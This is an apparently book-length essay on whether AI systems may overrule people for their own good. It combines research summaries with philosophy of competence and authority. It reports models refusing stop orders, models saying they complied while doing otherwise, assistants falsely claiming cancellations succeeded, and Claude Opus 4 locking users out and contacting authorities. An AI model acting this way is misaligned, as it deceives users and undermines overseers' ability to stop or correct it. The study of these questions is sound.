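If the assistant always asks, the human does best by refusing on version 1.0 and approving on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Old code can at worst fail harmlessly, and the human then knows that any question is about new code.

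Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant never needs to defer if it sees everything the human sees, and can always defer without loss if the human sees everything it sees. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant ask less often, because the two can then divide the decisions better. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the average value rose from 1 to 4/3 when the human was told exactly which version she had. The assistant then ran one kind of code without asking, though it had previously asked about both kinds.

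Communication can remove the assistant's reason for acting alone. If the assistant can tell a rational human everything it has observed, and communicating has no drawbacks, it can leave every decision to them without making the result worse. So if the retired man's assistant knows about his friend's debts, it can tell him and let him decide. By the same theorem, if the man could tell the assistant everything he knew, it would have no further reason to ask him.

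## What present AI systems do when they think people are mistaken

In the off-switch game, whether a machine defers to people depends on how often it expects them to be wrong. Researchers have begun to measure what language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, expect of people, and what they do when an instruction conflicts with the choice they would have made. A model can rate human reasoning below its own and still follow orders, or ignore an order out of carelessness rather than a judgment about the person who gave it. The experiments contain much less evidence of models taking control of people's affairs to protect them, which goes well beyond either behavior.

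### Rating humans as less rational

Most of the evidence on how models rate people comes from a guessing game that economists have used since the 1990s. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If the others work this out and guess 33, the best guess is about 22, and if they guess 22, it is about 15. Players who all reason perfectly, and know this about each other, guess 0. So a low guess usually means that a player expects the others to do a lot of reasoning.

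Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave the game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model played 50 times against "humans", 50 against "other AI models" and 50 against "AI models like you". The guesses of 21 models clearly depended on the opponent, with a median of 20 against humans and 0 against both kinds of AI. Kim concludes that these models rank themselves above other AIs, and other AIs above humans.

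Guesses differed greatly between human and AI opponents, but by only 1.15 points on average between other AIs and "AI models like you". Twelve of the 21 models typically guessed 0 against any AI, so they had little room to go lower, though nearly all of the 21 had a slightly lower average against models like themselves. A player can better predict opponents it knows are similar to it, so the lower guesses may reflect greater certainty about what those opponents will do rather than a higher opinion of itself. Kim selected the 21 models partly because they guessed lower against AIs than against humans, so their agreement on that point is not a separate finding. Of the other seven models, GPT-3.5 Turbo typically guessed 50 and GPT-4.1 nano typically guessed 0, whoever the opponent was.

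The models' low rating of humans is roughly accurate for this game. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people who had played it in earlier experiments. In one experiment, students averaged about 37, so the best reply was about 24. In another, first-year economics students averaged 29, for a best reply of about 20, and people at game theory conferences averaged 19, for a best reply of about 13. A model that guesses 20 against unspecified humans is doing well, and one that guessed 0 would usually lose.

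Only some AIs reason as well as other AIs expect. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play for money, first against other students and then against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The students guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the models, so they too expected more reasoning from AI than from people. Both models actually picked 50. Students who guessed 0 against the models said they expected them to reason well and, to the researchers' surprise, to cooperate. Players who tie share the prize, so a guess of 0 can be an offer to split it. Kim's models might have had similar reasons, in which case their guesses reflect more than how intelligent they thought their opponents were.

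Models can also overrate people. Alekseenko and colleagues tested five models from 2024 against the students who averaged 37. The best guess would have been 24, but four of the models guessed between about 10 and 21. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes the same pattern in later models, including Claude Sonnet 4. These models often lost because they played "too smart". The instructions in the 2024 tests told each model that it had the same skills and intelligence as its opponents, so some of the guesses may reflect a model playing the part of a student. A machine that overrated people this way in the off-switch game would defer to them too often, whereas a self-appointed guardian defers too rarely.

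Players in the guessing game cannot overrule one another, and a model that expects people to guess 30 is making a forecast it needs to win. Kim suggests that models with such low expectations might discount what people tell them or dominate joint decisions, but did not test this. The forecast also concerns one unusual skill, and someone who reasons only two steps ahead about other people's numbers may still know whether they want to lend money to a friend. Kim's results are therefore evidence of only the first step to guardianship, in which a system finds that it judges better than people, and only within a game. The second step is to judge people incompetent, which a model does not do merely by expecting them to play as people usually do.

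### Refusing an order

Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026), in *The Pushback Paradox*, tested what models do when an order conflicts with the choice that pays best. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children one marshmallow now or two later. Twelve models played sessions of up to 15 rounds, in two versions:

- In the "take" version, the model could have one marshmallow at once or two at the end. The user ordered it to take the one.
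- In the "wait" version, taking started a supply of one marshmallow per round, worth 15 if the model began immediately, while waiting to the end earned only three. The user ordered it to wait.

Bühler and colleagues treat obedience to the take order as a sign that a user could exploit the model, and obedience to the wait order as a sign that a user could stop it. Each model played each version 20 times.

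| Order to take the smaller reward | Order to wait and lose the larger one | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly obeyed | Mostly obeyed | Seven of the twelve |
| Refused | Obeyed | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Mostly refused | Mostly refused | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5-mini |
| Obeyed | Usually waited until the last round, then took | Qwen3-30B-A3B |

Qwen3-30B-A3B seems to have misunderstood the rules, since it took a marshmallow in the final round and then said that it had waited as instructed. That leaves two of twelve models that resisted being stopped. Claude Opus 4.6 disobeyed the wait order in 19 of 20 sessions, and in 11 of those it called the order a test or an attempt at manipulation. GPT-5-mini sometimes obeyed for a few rounds and then stopped obeying because taking would earn more marshmallows.

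Neither reason is paternalistic. The model received the marshmallows, so refusing improved its own score and did nothing for the user. Bühler and colleagues point out that a model that resists orders could protect a user from a bad outcome, or could overrule a user who has information it lacks. Their experiment could not show either, because the user had nothing at stake. Claude Opus 4.6 did resemble a guardian in explaining the order away. Once a model classifies an instruction as a trick, it no longer treats the instruction as evidence of what the user wants, much as a system disregards a patient's refusal after attributing it to fear.

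Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected a bad deal and still stopped when told to, which seems to be what one would want. But they waited in all 40 of their sessions, as would a model that always waits, whatever anyone says. Running both versions without any order would help to settle this. If the result holds, it is encouraging that Anthropic's model went from refusing to stop in one release to always stopping in the next. Bühler and colleagues see this as a sign that developers can choose how their models respond to such orders. They also warn that "take" was only a word in the model's reply. A model might choose differently if the word set off a real action.

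### Agreeing and then doing something else

A model can also resist an instruction without admitting it. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to read 50 files one at a time, though they could also process them all in a single batch. Shin defines the compliance gap as the share of sessions in which a model says it will follow the procedure, minus the share in which it does. When the instruction had no added emphasis, the models said they would follow it in at least 90% of 60 sessions but never did. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten of its sessions and used the batch every time, a gap of 100 percentage points.

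The 0% compliance rate depends heavily on the set-up. When the prompt explicitly ruled out batches, four of the six models complied in 90% to 100% of sessions, though GPT-4o never did and Llama 3.3 did so in only 10%. Removing the batch tool raised compliance from 0% to 75%. In another experiment, a single correction during the session secured compliance in all 30 cases. Shin argues that when training rewards what a model writes without checking what it does, a gap between the two is inevitable. Shin may be right about the cause, but a habit that one reminder can fix does not much resemble a guardian's conviction that the user has chosen badly.

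The phrase "algorithmic paternalism", from the title of a medical article that Shin cites, only partly fits. The models replaced the user's choice of method with their own, without the consent of the user, who had been told that the model would do as asked. But paternalism also requires acting for the user's good, and nothing in Shin's results suggests that the models did. In other tasks, models recorded the reasons for their decisions in 97% of sessions but masked private data before analysing it in only 4%, even though they had no batch tool to use as a shortcut. A model concerned for people's welfare would be unlikely to skip the privacy step. Shin attributes the behaviour, which he calls "False Compliance Sycophancy", to training that rewards detailed answers but not following a procedure.

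The gap matters for detecting guardians because users cannot rely on an assistant's own account of what it did. Shin showed nine people the text of the models' replies without the log of their actions. In 15 of the sessions the model had followed the instruction, but the majority recognised none of them. If the retired man's assistant kept the money in his account but told him it had sent the loan, its message would look the same as an honest one, and he would have to check his bank statement to find out.

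Assistants that shop and book for people also override their users' instructions, with no sign of wanting to protect them. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 openly available models on tasks such as booking flights and renting apartments for simulated users. Each user had named two personal details that the assistant should ask about before sharing. In 22% of the tasks, the assistant sent one of these details without asking. The task was doable, since a simple rule-based program made no such mistakes and asked no unnecessary questions, and the best model, Gemma 4 31B, shared a detail without consent in only 2% of tasks.

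Liu also had the assistants cancel services for users while the provider tried to keep the customer. Four of the models accepted an offer or a pause when the user had not ruled out special offers in advance. In 184 of 440 cases where the provider's obstacles prevented the cancellation, the assistant dishonestly told the user that it had gone through. These users did not get what they had asked for because their assistants gave in to a website. Counting how often models depart from instructions would therefore be a poor way to find self-appointed guardians, since most cases would involve weakness or carelessness.

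### Taking control to protect someone

A guardian must be willing to act against someone for an aim it considers more important. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) studied a related choice, in which a model can keep a goal only by doing something harmful. They presented the same dilemmas to one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in several forms. The simplest was a choice between two lettered options, and the most realistic was a simulated mailbox where the model had to find the facts itself.

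In one experiment, a model first compared goals with other goals and harms with other harms. Its answers were used to score how important it considered each goal and how serious it considered each harm. Adding the two scores together explained more than half of the variation in its choices on a held-back set of dilemmas. The model chose harm more readily when the goal was more important and less readily when the harm was more serious. If the same holds for protective goals, a model will tolerate more harm when it believes it is preventing a catastrophe than when it is trying to prevent a bad loan.

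Jaipersaud and Creager also showed that a low rate of harmful actions can be misleading. They split the rate into two parts:

harmful actions = (how often the model settles the dilemma) × (how often it settles it by doing harm)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model reaches a decision about the dilemma in 20% of runs and chooses harm in 60% of those. It then acts harmfully in 12% of all runs, refuses in only 8%, and never reaches a decision in the other 80%. In the more realistic simulations, the rate of harm was low mostly because the model often didn't reach a decision. The more the model had to discover about the dilemma, the less often it acted harmfully. A more capable model might reach a decision more often, so the low rate is only weak reassurance about later models.

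The study covers a single model, and Jaipersaud and Creager chose its goals. In October 2026 Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory, reported that GLM-5.3 had apparently worked out its goals for itself and seemed to be protecting what it believed its developers wanted. This is closer to guardianship, because the model was acting on its own estimate of someone else's wishes, which could be wrong. But protecting what developers want is different from overruling them for their own good.

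*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines whether models protect other AI systems from bad treatment. Claude models were the most protective, while GPT models took protective action in 36% of cases and Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in 20%. The strongest actions were redirecting the work and refusing to take part, which gives a model no power over anyone. In some settings GPT mostly added a filter that blocked abusive messages, and it usually explained this as a way to keep the text on topic, so an action that protects someone may have another purpose.

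In 2025 Anthropic reported tests in which its Claude Opus 4 model came closer to a takeover. When users were doing something seriously wrong and the instructions encouraged the model to take initiative, it often took bold steps that nobody had asked for, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement. But it was protecting other people from the user, which is closer to policing than to guardianship.

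These experiments show a narrow form of the first of the five steps to guardianship, in which a model rates its own reasoning above people's. They also show the fourth step, intervention, by models that were cutting corners, improving a score or trying to stop wrongdoing. They do not show a model judging an ordinary adult incompetent, taking a guardian's powers for that reason, or keeping those powers after the danger has passed.

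An experiment could test for the missing steps using a case like the retired man's loan. The assistant would control the account and could do anything from warning the man to taking over. In some runs he would explain the risk correctly and still want to lend the money, and in others he would be confused about it. If the assistant took over equally often in both, it would be responding to his choice and not to his capacity to make it. The researchers could also vary who stood to lose the money, since an assistant that steps in only when someone else would bear the loss is not being paternalistic. They could then tell the assistant that the friend had repaid the loan and see whether it gave the account back.

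## Whether incompetence is measured against a fixed standard or against a cleverer mind

An AI system that predicts people will reason badly still needs a standard of competence before it can classify anyone as incompetent. The philosopher Daniel Wikler asked what would happen if much more intelligent beings treated ordinary adults the way ordinary adults treat people with intellectual disabilities. Wikler meant humans who had enhanced their own intelligence, but the argument applies equally to AI systems.

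### Wikler's challenge

Societies bar some adults from voting or making certain financial decisions because of their limited mental abilities, and sometimes restrict where they can go. Most people accept that at least some of these restrictions are justified for the person's own good. According to Bostrom and Savulescu (2008), in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, Wikler imagines a large population as far above normal people in intelligence as normal people are above those now regarded as incompetent. If ordinary adults may restrict people with intellectual disabilities, why shouldn't this population be allowed to restrict ordinary adults?

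Wikler separates the claim that people have equal abilities, which is false, from the claim that all competent people should have the same civic status, which may well be true. Even if the second claim is true, somebody has to decide who is competent, so replying that all people are equal doesn't settle the matter. On the relative view, people are incompetent if they fall far enough short of others. On the threshold view, they are incompetent if they lack the ability that the decisions in their lives require, however clever anyone else is.

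The relative view makes a person's rights depend on who else exists. An adult could become incompetent overnight because a company had released a better model. *Enhancement and obsolescence* describes a possible future in which human brains go out of date as quickly as cameras and computers do, because people born a few years later have far greater powers. On the relative view, each enhanced generation could become wards of the next, and an AI guardian could become a ward of its own successor.

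Wikler defended the threshold view in 1979. *Coercive paternalism and the intelligence continuum* (Cofnas, 2020) explains his argument that each task requires a certain level of intelligence, and that intelligence beyond that level doesn't make anyone more competent at it. For example, a mathematician is no more competent to use a bus timetable than anyone else who can read it. Wikler thought that people of normal intelligence could perform all the tasks that modern society requires, so they were all equally entitled to run their own lives. Joel Feinberg accepted the argument and applied it to the "task" of living by one's own values.

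### A threshold that moves

The threshold view seems to protect ordinary adults from any superior intelligence, but the threshold depends on how demanding society is. Wikler compares a farm with a city, where intelligence is a greater advantage. Someone with a mild intellectual disability might manage well on a farm, among familiar jobs and neighbours, but not in a city full of leases and credit agreements. If the city spreads over the farm, that person can become incompetent without having changed. *Questions of Competence*, a book by anthropologists and sociologists, argues that cultures differ in how they classify people as incompetent, drawing on places as different as Greenland, Uganda and the United States.

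Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a person's ability is 100, that daily life requires 70, and that the relative view allows a gap of 50 between the person and the cleverest mind around. If a mind of 1,000 appears, the person becomes incompetent on the relative view but not on the threshold view. Now suppose that the new mind redesigns banks, courts and hospitals to suit itself, so that daily life requires 130. The person is then incompetent on the threshold view too. If the demands of daily life always rise with the abilities of the cleverest mind, people who are incompetent on the relative view will eventually be incompetent on the threshold view as well. Real abilities do not fit on a single scale, but the demands of managing money, choosing medical treatment or voting can each rise past a person's ability in the same way.

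Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, describes a political version. Ordinary adults have set up democratic institutions that some people with cognitive disabilities cannot understand. By the same reasoning, far more capable beings might be entitled to set up institutions that ordinary adults could not understand, which would exclude those adults from politics. Douglas suggests that becoming liable to this treatment might itself be a harm.

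This could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose banks let AI systems negotiate every loan, and the contracts grow to thousands of pages. A retired man who understands what it means to lend money to a friend could not follow them, and his assistant could truthfully report that he was unable to manage his own finances. Wikler tentatively concludes that, in some circumstances at least, cognitively superior agents might have a duty to treat ordinary adults paternalistically.

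Such a division could develop even in a free society. In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) imagines a democracy where genetic enhancement is safe, affordable and voluntary, but many people refuse it because they distrust the authorities. Bognar assumes that the state respects their refusal, but a government of enhanced people might instead treat it as further proof that the others could not look after themselves.

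Wikler's argument is strong, but it assumes that more capable minds would make life harder to manage, when they could also make it easier. A person with a good translator can live in a country whose language they do not speak, and an assistant that explained a long contract in a page would reduce the skill needed to understand it. Many adults with intellectual disabilities vote, marry and work when they have the right support. An AI system that made society too complicated and then offered guardianship as the remedy would be using a problem it had created to justify that guardianship, when it could have offered help or a simpler system.

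Keeping society simple has drawbacks, though. If an incomprehensible medical system saved many more lives, ordinary adults might not be entitled to insist on one they could understand, since they do not generally keep their own institutions simple enough for everyone with an intellectual disability. Anyone who would not accept this for themselves has a reason to ask whether present restrictions on people with intellectual disabilities go too far. Wikler's comparison can therefore support giving those people more freedom, as well as giving everyone else less.

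### Why a gap is not enough

The philosopher Michael Gentzel rejects Wikler's conclusion on classical liberal grounds. He argues that under liberalism, competent people may restrict incompetent people for their own good, but enhanced people may not restrict normal ones. This is a good reply to the relative view, because a normal adult does not become incompetent by living alongside someone cleverer. But the argument works best if competence means a fixed level of ability. If competence means coping with whatever society exists, normal adults could lose it, and liberalism would then permit restricting them.

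*Epistocratic Paternalism* (Estlund, 2019) sets out an exception to the right against paternalism called the competence gap proviso. Interference is sometimes justified when a person is below some threshold of competence and interfering would prevent serious enough errors. Estlund warns that the name leaves out the threshold, and that a gap alone is probably not enough. Being even better at deciding does not entitle anyone to interfere with a person who already decides quite well.

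The proviso has two conditions, and an AI system's greater ability helps it meet only one. A more capable system may prevent more errors, but this doesn't affect whether the person is below the threshold. A system ten times better than today's would therefore have no stronger claim over an adult above that threshold.

Ian Carter would stop the comparison earlier. *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (Carter 2011) argues that respecting people means treating them as "opaque", paying attention only to their outward features as agents (opacity respect). Once people are above a minimum level of ability, others should not act on assessments of how much ability they have. *Basic Equality and Contexts of Opacity Respect* calls this "evaluative abstinence".

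Carter bases equality on what the philosopher John Rawls called a range property, the property of falling within a certain range. A town near the French border is just as much in France as a town far from it. In the same way, two people can both be above the minimum although one reasons much better. Carter (2021) adds in *Basic Equality Revisited* that nobody has to deny the underlying differences. An AI system could therefore believe, correctly, that it reasons better than its users and still show them opacity respect, as long as it did not treat that belief as a reason to take charge.

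It is less clear who has this duty. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, distinguishes two accounts. On the first, only the state owes citizens opacity respect. A private company's assistant might then be exempt. On the second, "twofold" account, individuals must not judge one another's basic capacities as agents, and the state must also refrain from judging certain other capacities. The assistant could then perhaps judge a user's skill at picking shares but not their basic ability to run their own life. An AI system that handled welfare claims for a government would have to ignore more.

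Opacity respect also depends on where the minimum lies. A superintelligence could set it so high that every human fell below it and only other superintelligences qualified. Someone also has to check whether a person meets the minimum, which seems to require the inspection that Carter wants to avoid. The law's presumption of capacity would mostly solve this, as long as the system did not treat disagreement as a reason to doubt someone's capacity. Otherwise, a system that often disagreed with people would constantly inspect them.

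### Weighing ability against harm

These replies all rely on a threshold, and den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, doubts that there is one. People have decision-making abilities to different degrees. Calling someone competent is a judgement that they have enough ability for others to let their decision stand, and in practice people demand more when the risks are greater. Den Hartogh thinks they are really weighing several things together:

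- how well the person can make decisions;
- how much harm the decision may do to the person;
- how much the decision matters to the person's own values and sense of self; and
- how invasive it would be to interfere.

A law requiring moped helmets interferes very little with most people's lives, whereas locking someone in an institution interferes enormously. Den Hartogh would discuss these considerations openly and drop the yes-or-no idea of competence, along with the distinction between soft and hard paternalism.

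The argument for tying the threshold to the stakes starts from autonomy. If control over one's own life were all that mattered, anyone who could tell the options apart and choose between them would count as competent. Doctors and courts require more, so they must also give weight to something else, such as the person's welfare. Defenders of a fixed threshold could reply that autonomy means shaping a life around lasting values, which takes more ability. Den Hartogh answers that, if so, more ability should be required when a decision puts those values at greater risk, and the threshold still depends on what is at stake.

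Mark Wicclair objected that risk-based standards could make a patient competent to accept an operation but incompetent to refuse it. Den Hartogh agrees that this would be wrong, because authority over a choice includes the authority to choose badly. A patient who is incompetent to refuse cannot validly accept either, so someone else must consent. The risks can still help determine how much ability the whole choice requires. If an AI assistant obeys a man when he decides against a loan but declares him incompetent when he decides in favour, it is assessing his answer rather than his competence.

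It would be risky for a self-appointed guardian to weigh the harm, the person's ability and the person's values, because it would be estimating all three by itself. Den Hartogh does not simply give authority to whoever judges better, because that would let people interfere whenever they were sure that someone was making a mistake, which would damage trust and self-respect. Den Hartogh also concedes that people can misjudge one another's real interests, and calls this the strongest argument for making authority depend on ability alone, at least in law. This seems especially important for AI systems, since one mistaken estimate could affect millions of users in the same way.

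Cofnas also challenges the threshold, arguing that differences in intelligence within the normal range matter. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Cofnas cites evidence that people with lower IQ scores are more likely to make self-destructive choices, and concludes that coercive paternalism may sometimes be appropriate for them. But an average difference between groups does not show that a particular person cannot understand a particular decision. And if a higher score can justify overruling someone of normal intelligence, a sufficiently capable AI system could use the same argument to overrule the people with the highest scores.

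Roberts (2017), in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, keeps a threshold for competence but raises it for riskier decisions. People must show that they can acquire knowledge, choose suitable means to their ends, and form and revise a plan for their life. The riskier the decision, the more of these abilities they must show. Crucially, Roberts measures risk by the person's own values.

In one of Roberts's cases, a magician who works as a barista asks a surgeon to amputate his hand. He still dreams of performing full time and hates depending on others, so the loss would be terrible by his own standards. He therefore faces a high threshold for competence, which he fails to meet. In another case, Sandra has wanted a leg amputation for years and has tried living with crutches and a wheelchair. She accepts the inconvenience, so she faces a low threshold, which the magician could have met,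 and the surgeon operates. Someone who meets their threshold is protected from being blocked, delayed further or tested again for competence. Den Hartogh's weighing sets no point at which the questioning must stop.

### The loan under each standard

The retired man's $60,000 loan to his friend would cost him $40,000 on average, half his savings. Suppose he understands this and can explain why he wants to go ahead. What his assistant may do depends heavily on the standard it uses to judge his competence.

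| Standard | What the assistant considers | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Relative view | Whether it reasons much better than he does | It may block the loan and take over the account |
| Threshold view, including Estlund's proviso | Whether he can make this kind of decision | It sends the money |
| Carter's opacity respect | Whether he is above the minimum, and nothing finer | It can give him the odds, then sends the money |
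| Den Hartogh's weighing | His ability, the likely loss, the friendship and the invasiveness of stopping him | A short hold is easy to justify, a takeover is hard, and a block is possible |
| Roberts's rising threshold | How bad the loss would be by his own values | It sends the money if he shows enough ability for that level of risk |

In Roberts's view, how much understanding the man has to show depends heavily on his aims. He has to show a good deal if he is counting on repayment to heat his home, but less if he cares more about the shop than about the savings. An assistant whose model of his values leaves out friendship will overestimate the risk, as judged by those values, and set the threshold too high. He should therefore be able to correct its account of his values before it tests him against them.

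### Decisions that endanger everyone

Suppose a laboratory director wants to release an engineered virus that could wipe out a disease but might start a pandemic. Stopping the release to protect other people is not paternalism, and it does not require judging the director incompetent. A regulator could consider the director brilliant and still refuse permission, and so could an AI system with authority to enforce safety rules.

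Roberts's standard would work badly here because a director who did not mind dying would face a low threshold, although the risk would fall mostly on other people. Den Hartogh's weighing has the opposite weakness if an AI system extends it to cover harm to everyone, not just harm to oneself. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. A system that gave these deaths their full weight could find a reason to override almost any choice with a remote link to a catastrophe. It would also have to estimate very small probabilities, and nobody has a long record of similar cases to check those estimates against.

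The case is harder when a whole population votes to accept such a risk. On the threshold view, competence depends on the task, and people who can run their own lives may be unable to judge the dangers of a new virus. Perhaps no human could judge them well enough. If so, the view gives some support to letting a more capable system decide whether to accept the risk, but none to letting it manage the voters' savings.

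Estlund points out that political decisions affect other people so deeply that the case for overruling incompetent decision-makers may look stronger in politics than in private life. A possible right to what he calls symmetrical subjection weighs against this. Under that right, nobody has a legal power over another person who lacks the same power over them. Citizens in a democracy are subject to one another's votes, but an AI system with a veto would have a power over them that they did not have over it. Estlund thinks a large enough difference in competence might override this right, and that defenders of democracy need an answer, though he does not claim they lack one.

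People could avoid some of this difficulty by agreeing in advance to forbid particular acts, such as releasing certain kinds of virus, no matter who proposes them. An AI system enforcing that rule would have to recognise the forbidden viruses, but not rank anyone's intelligence.

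## Why knowing better does not give a right to decide for others

When someone cannot make a decision, somebody else has to make it, but the person's incapacity does not determine who. A daughter, a doctor, a court and an AI system might all be willing. The obvious argument for the AI system is that it knows best. Political philosophers have debated that kind of argument since Plato, mostly to work out who should govern a country, and much of what they say also applies to an assistant with access to one man's savings.

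### Experts and bosses

The argument for rule by the wise has three premises:

1. Some decisions are better than others.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions those are.
3. Those who know better should rule.

In Plato's *Republic*, a small class of guardians governs a city for the good of everyone in it. They train from childhood and may not own property. The idea is attractive if governing is like medicine, where nobody would settle a diagnosis by vote.

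In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls inferring authority from knowledge the expert/boss fallacy. Even in medicine, a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. A skilled surgeon who operated on people after they had refused would be committing assault, even if they recovered well.

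In a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound, Estlund put the challenge as "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" One possible answer is that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. Estlund pointed out that Catholics would then have a right to rule everyone else if Catholicism were correct. If they were powerful enough, they could act on that right without anyone else agreeing that Catholicism was correct. A capable AI system could likewise take charge without anyone else agreeing that it knew best.

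### Authority that reasonable people could accept

Estlund thinks expertise can justify authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to all qualified points of view. Crazy or vicious views, such as the belief that one race should rule the others, do not qualify, but a mistaken view can. The claim fails if a reasonable objection to it is possible, regardless of how many people actually object.

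Estlund doubts that any division of citizens into those who know and those who don't would be acceptable to every reasonable citizen. Even if education makes people better at politics, a reasonable citizen could suspect that educated people share some unnoticed bias that outweighs the benefit. People could likewise suspect an AI system of a hidden flaw, and they would have more evidence for it, since Shin found models that agreed to follow a procedure and then ignored it.

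The quality of decisions still matters to Estlund, who compares democracy to trial by jury. Within limits, a verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because trials are fairly good at finding the truth and people with very different outlooks can see that they are. A jailer who is sure, correctly, that a prisoner is innocent still may not unlock the cell. Estlund adds that such a system can bind people who never agreed to it, if refusing to agree would have been wrong. He calls this normative consent and applies it to the duty to obey, not to coercion or other invasive acts, so it does not support an AI system that coerces people on the grounds that nobody could decently refuse its help.

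In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound), Caplan suspected that Estlund's acceptability test came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. If popularity decides which views are reasonable, he argued, experts can never prevail over the majority. If it doesn't, he was ready to call many of the public's economic views unreasonable, and he asked how wrong a majority could be before it lost its right to rule. Estlund replied in *General Acceptability Doesn’t Presuppose Democracy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that popularity plays no part in the test. If every reasonable point of view could accept that economists were wiser, their wisdom would justify their rule, within limits, and the case for democracy would fail. This answers the charge of circularity but leaves open how wrong a majority can be before it loses its right to rule. A machine guardian could exploit that open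 question by classifying everyone who objected to it as unreasonable.

In *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, Mulligan objects that the test would rule out democracy too. In theory, if each voter independently has a 52% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote among more than 2,633 people is more likely to be right than a despot who is right 98% of the time. But voters may share biases, and Caplan's research suggests that the public consistently underrates the benefits of markets and foreign trade. A reasonable person could therefore suspect that these biases outweigh the advantage of numbers. Mulligan argues that an objection cannot be sound if it would defeat every plausible form of government.

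Estlund anticipated this. He argues that under majority rule, the losers of a vote are subject to the winners on that one decision, but people with extra votes would rule the rest formally and permanently. That needs an extra justification, and without one the default is equal votes. Mulligan answers that unelected officials already hold a great deal of power over citizens. He adds that if all authority needs justifying, the default should be no government at all.

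Mulligan's reply damages Estlund's defence of equal votes, but it gives little support to the case for a machine guardian. No human could ever become a ruler under such a guardian, so the inequality would be permanent, unlike the inequality between officials and citizens. And if nobody has authority over the retired man by default, he decides for himself whether to lend his savings to his friend.

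### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers the strongest route from competence to authority. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks how anyone could be justified in demanding that other people submit their will to theirs. His answer, the service conception, is that authority helps people do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

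- By following the authority's directives, the person would act better on the reasons that already apply to them than by relying on their own judgement. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.
- On the matter in question, acting well is more important than deciding for oneself.
- The authority bases its directives on the reasons that already apply to the person.

A directive that meets these conditions replaces the person's own weighing of the matter. Consent has only a small supporting role, so a very capable AI adviser might seem to have authority over people who never appointed it.

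Suppose the retired man takes six medicines that interact, and his assistant works out the safest times to take them. He would do better with its timetable than with one he worked out himself, the timetable serves his health, and he loses little by leaving the work to the assistant. The assistant seems to meet all three conditions.

The loan is different because Raz thinks that people partly create what is valuable in their lives by taking on friendships, projects and commitments. Deciding how much to risk for an old friend is part of the friendship, so the assistant could be right about the odds and still lack authority. If the bank had designed the assistant to protect the bank's deposits, the assistant would also fail the requirement to act on the user's reasons, however accurate its forecasts.

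Authority over the medicines would still be much less than a guardian's power. *Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff, 2016) separates whether someone has a duty to obey from whether anyone may force them to. The man might be wrong to ignore the timetable, but that would not entitle the assistant to lock the medicine cabinet until the right hour.

Raz later wrote that people must be able to know who has legitimate authority over them. Kirby argues that this requirement conflicts with other parts of Raz's work. If people must reliably believe that an authority is legitimate, they can obey it and still rely on their own judgement, since that judgement led them to it. But then Raz loses support for his view that governments may act on the true account of a good life even when citizens reject it. Kirby concludes that Raz has to choose between the requirement and this view of government. A self-appointed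 guardian needs the version of Raz's theory without the requirement, because it claims authority over people who do not recognise it.

### Finding the right expert

In the "non-compensation argument", Viehoff accepts that expertise can sometimes create a duty to obey, but only because it makes up for the unreliability of the person who would obey. Expertise can do this only if that person is better at identifying the expert than at judging the original question.

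Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a man decides correctly 70% of the time by himself and a genuine expert does so 90% of the time. If false experts were always wrong, he would gain by deferring only if he picked the genuine one more than about 78% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.78 is roughly 0.7. If false experts were right half the time, he would need to pick correctly only more than half the time. The more damage a bad adviser could do, the better he has to be at judging advisers, and a bad adviser that controlled his money, medicine and post could do a lot.

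People can often pass this test on technical matters. In Viehoff's example, a passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor who cannot perform the resuscitation directs someone else. The helper already has a duty to save the passenger and should do as the doctor says. People can also judge a shoemaker by whether the shoes fit, without knowing how to make shoes. Patients could similarly judge an AI system's diagnoses by whether people recovered.

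Moral experts are harder to identify, because people can judge someone's moral record only by their own considered view of what was right. Two people who disagree deeply will therefore tend to recognise different moral experts. A government cannot rest its authority on this kind of recognition, because it needs most people to have reason to obey the same authority, and it tells them what to do all things considered, which always involves moral judgement.

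A person can also benefit from authority without knowing what justifies it, as a child does who obeys a parent simply for being the parent. Citizens might follow an AI system in the same way, because it was famous or because everybody else did. Viehoff thinks this would be unstable in politics, because power attracts people who acquire whatever mark the public takes as a sign of expertise without acquiring the expertise, and the public cannot tell who has it. The state can step in when parents fail, but usually nobody can step in when a whole political system fails. Fame would be an unreliable sign of an AI system's expertise too, since a popular assistant would be just as famous after an update that damaged its judgement.

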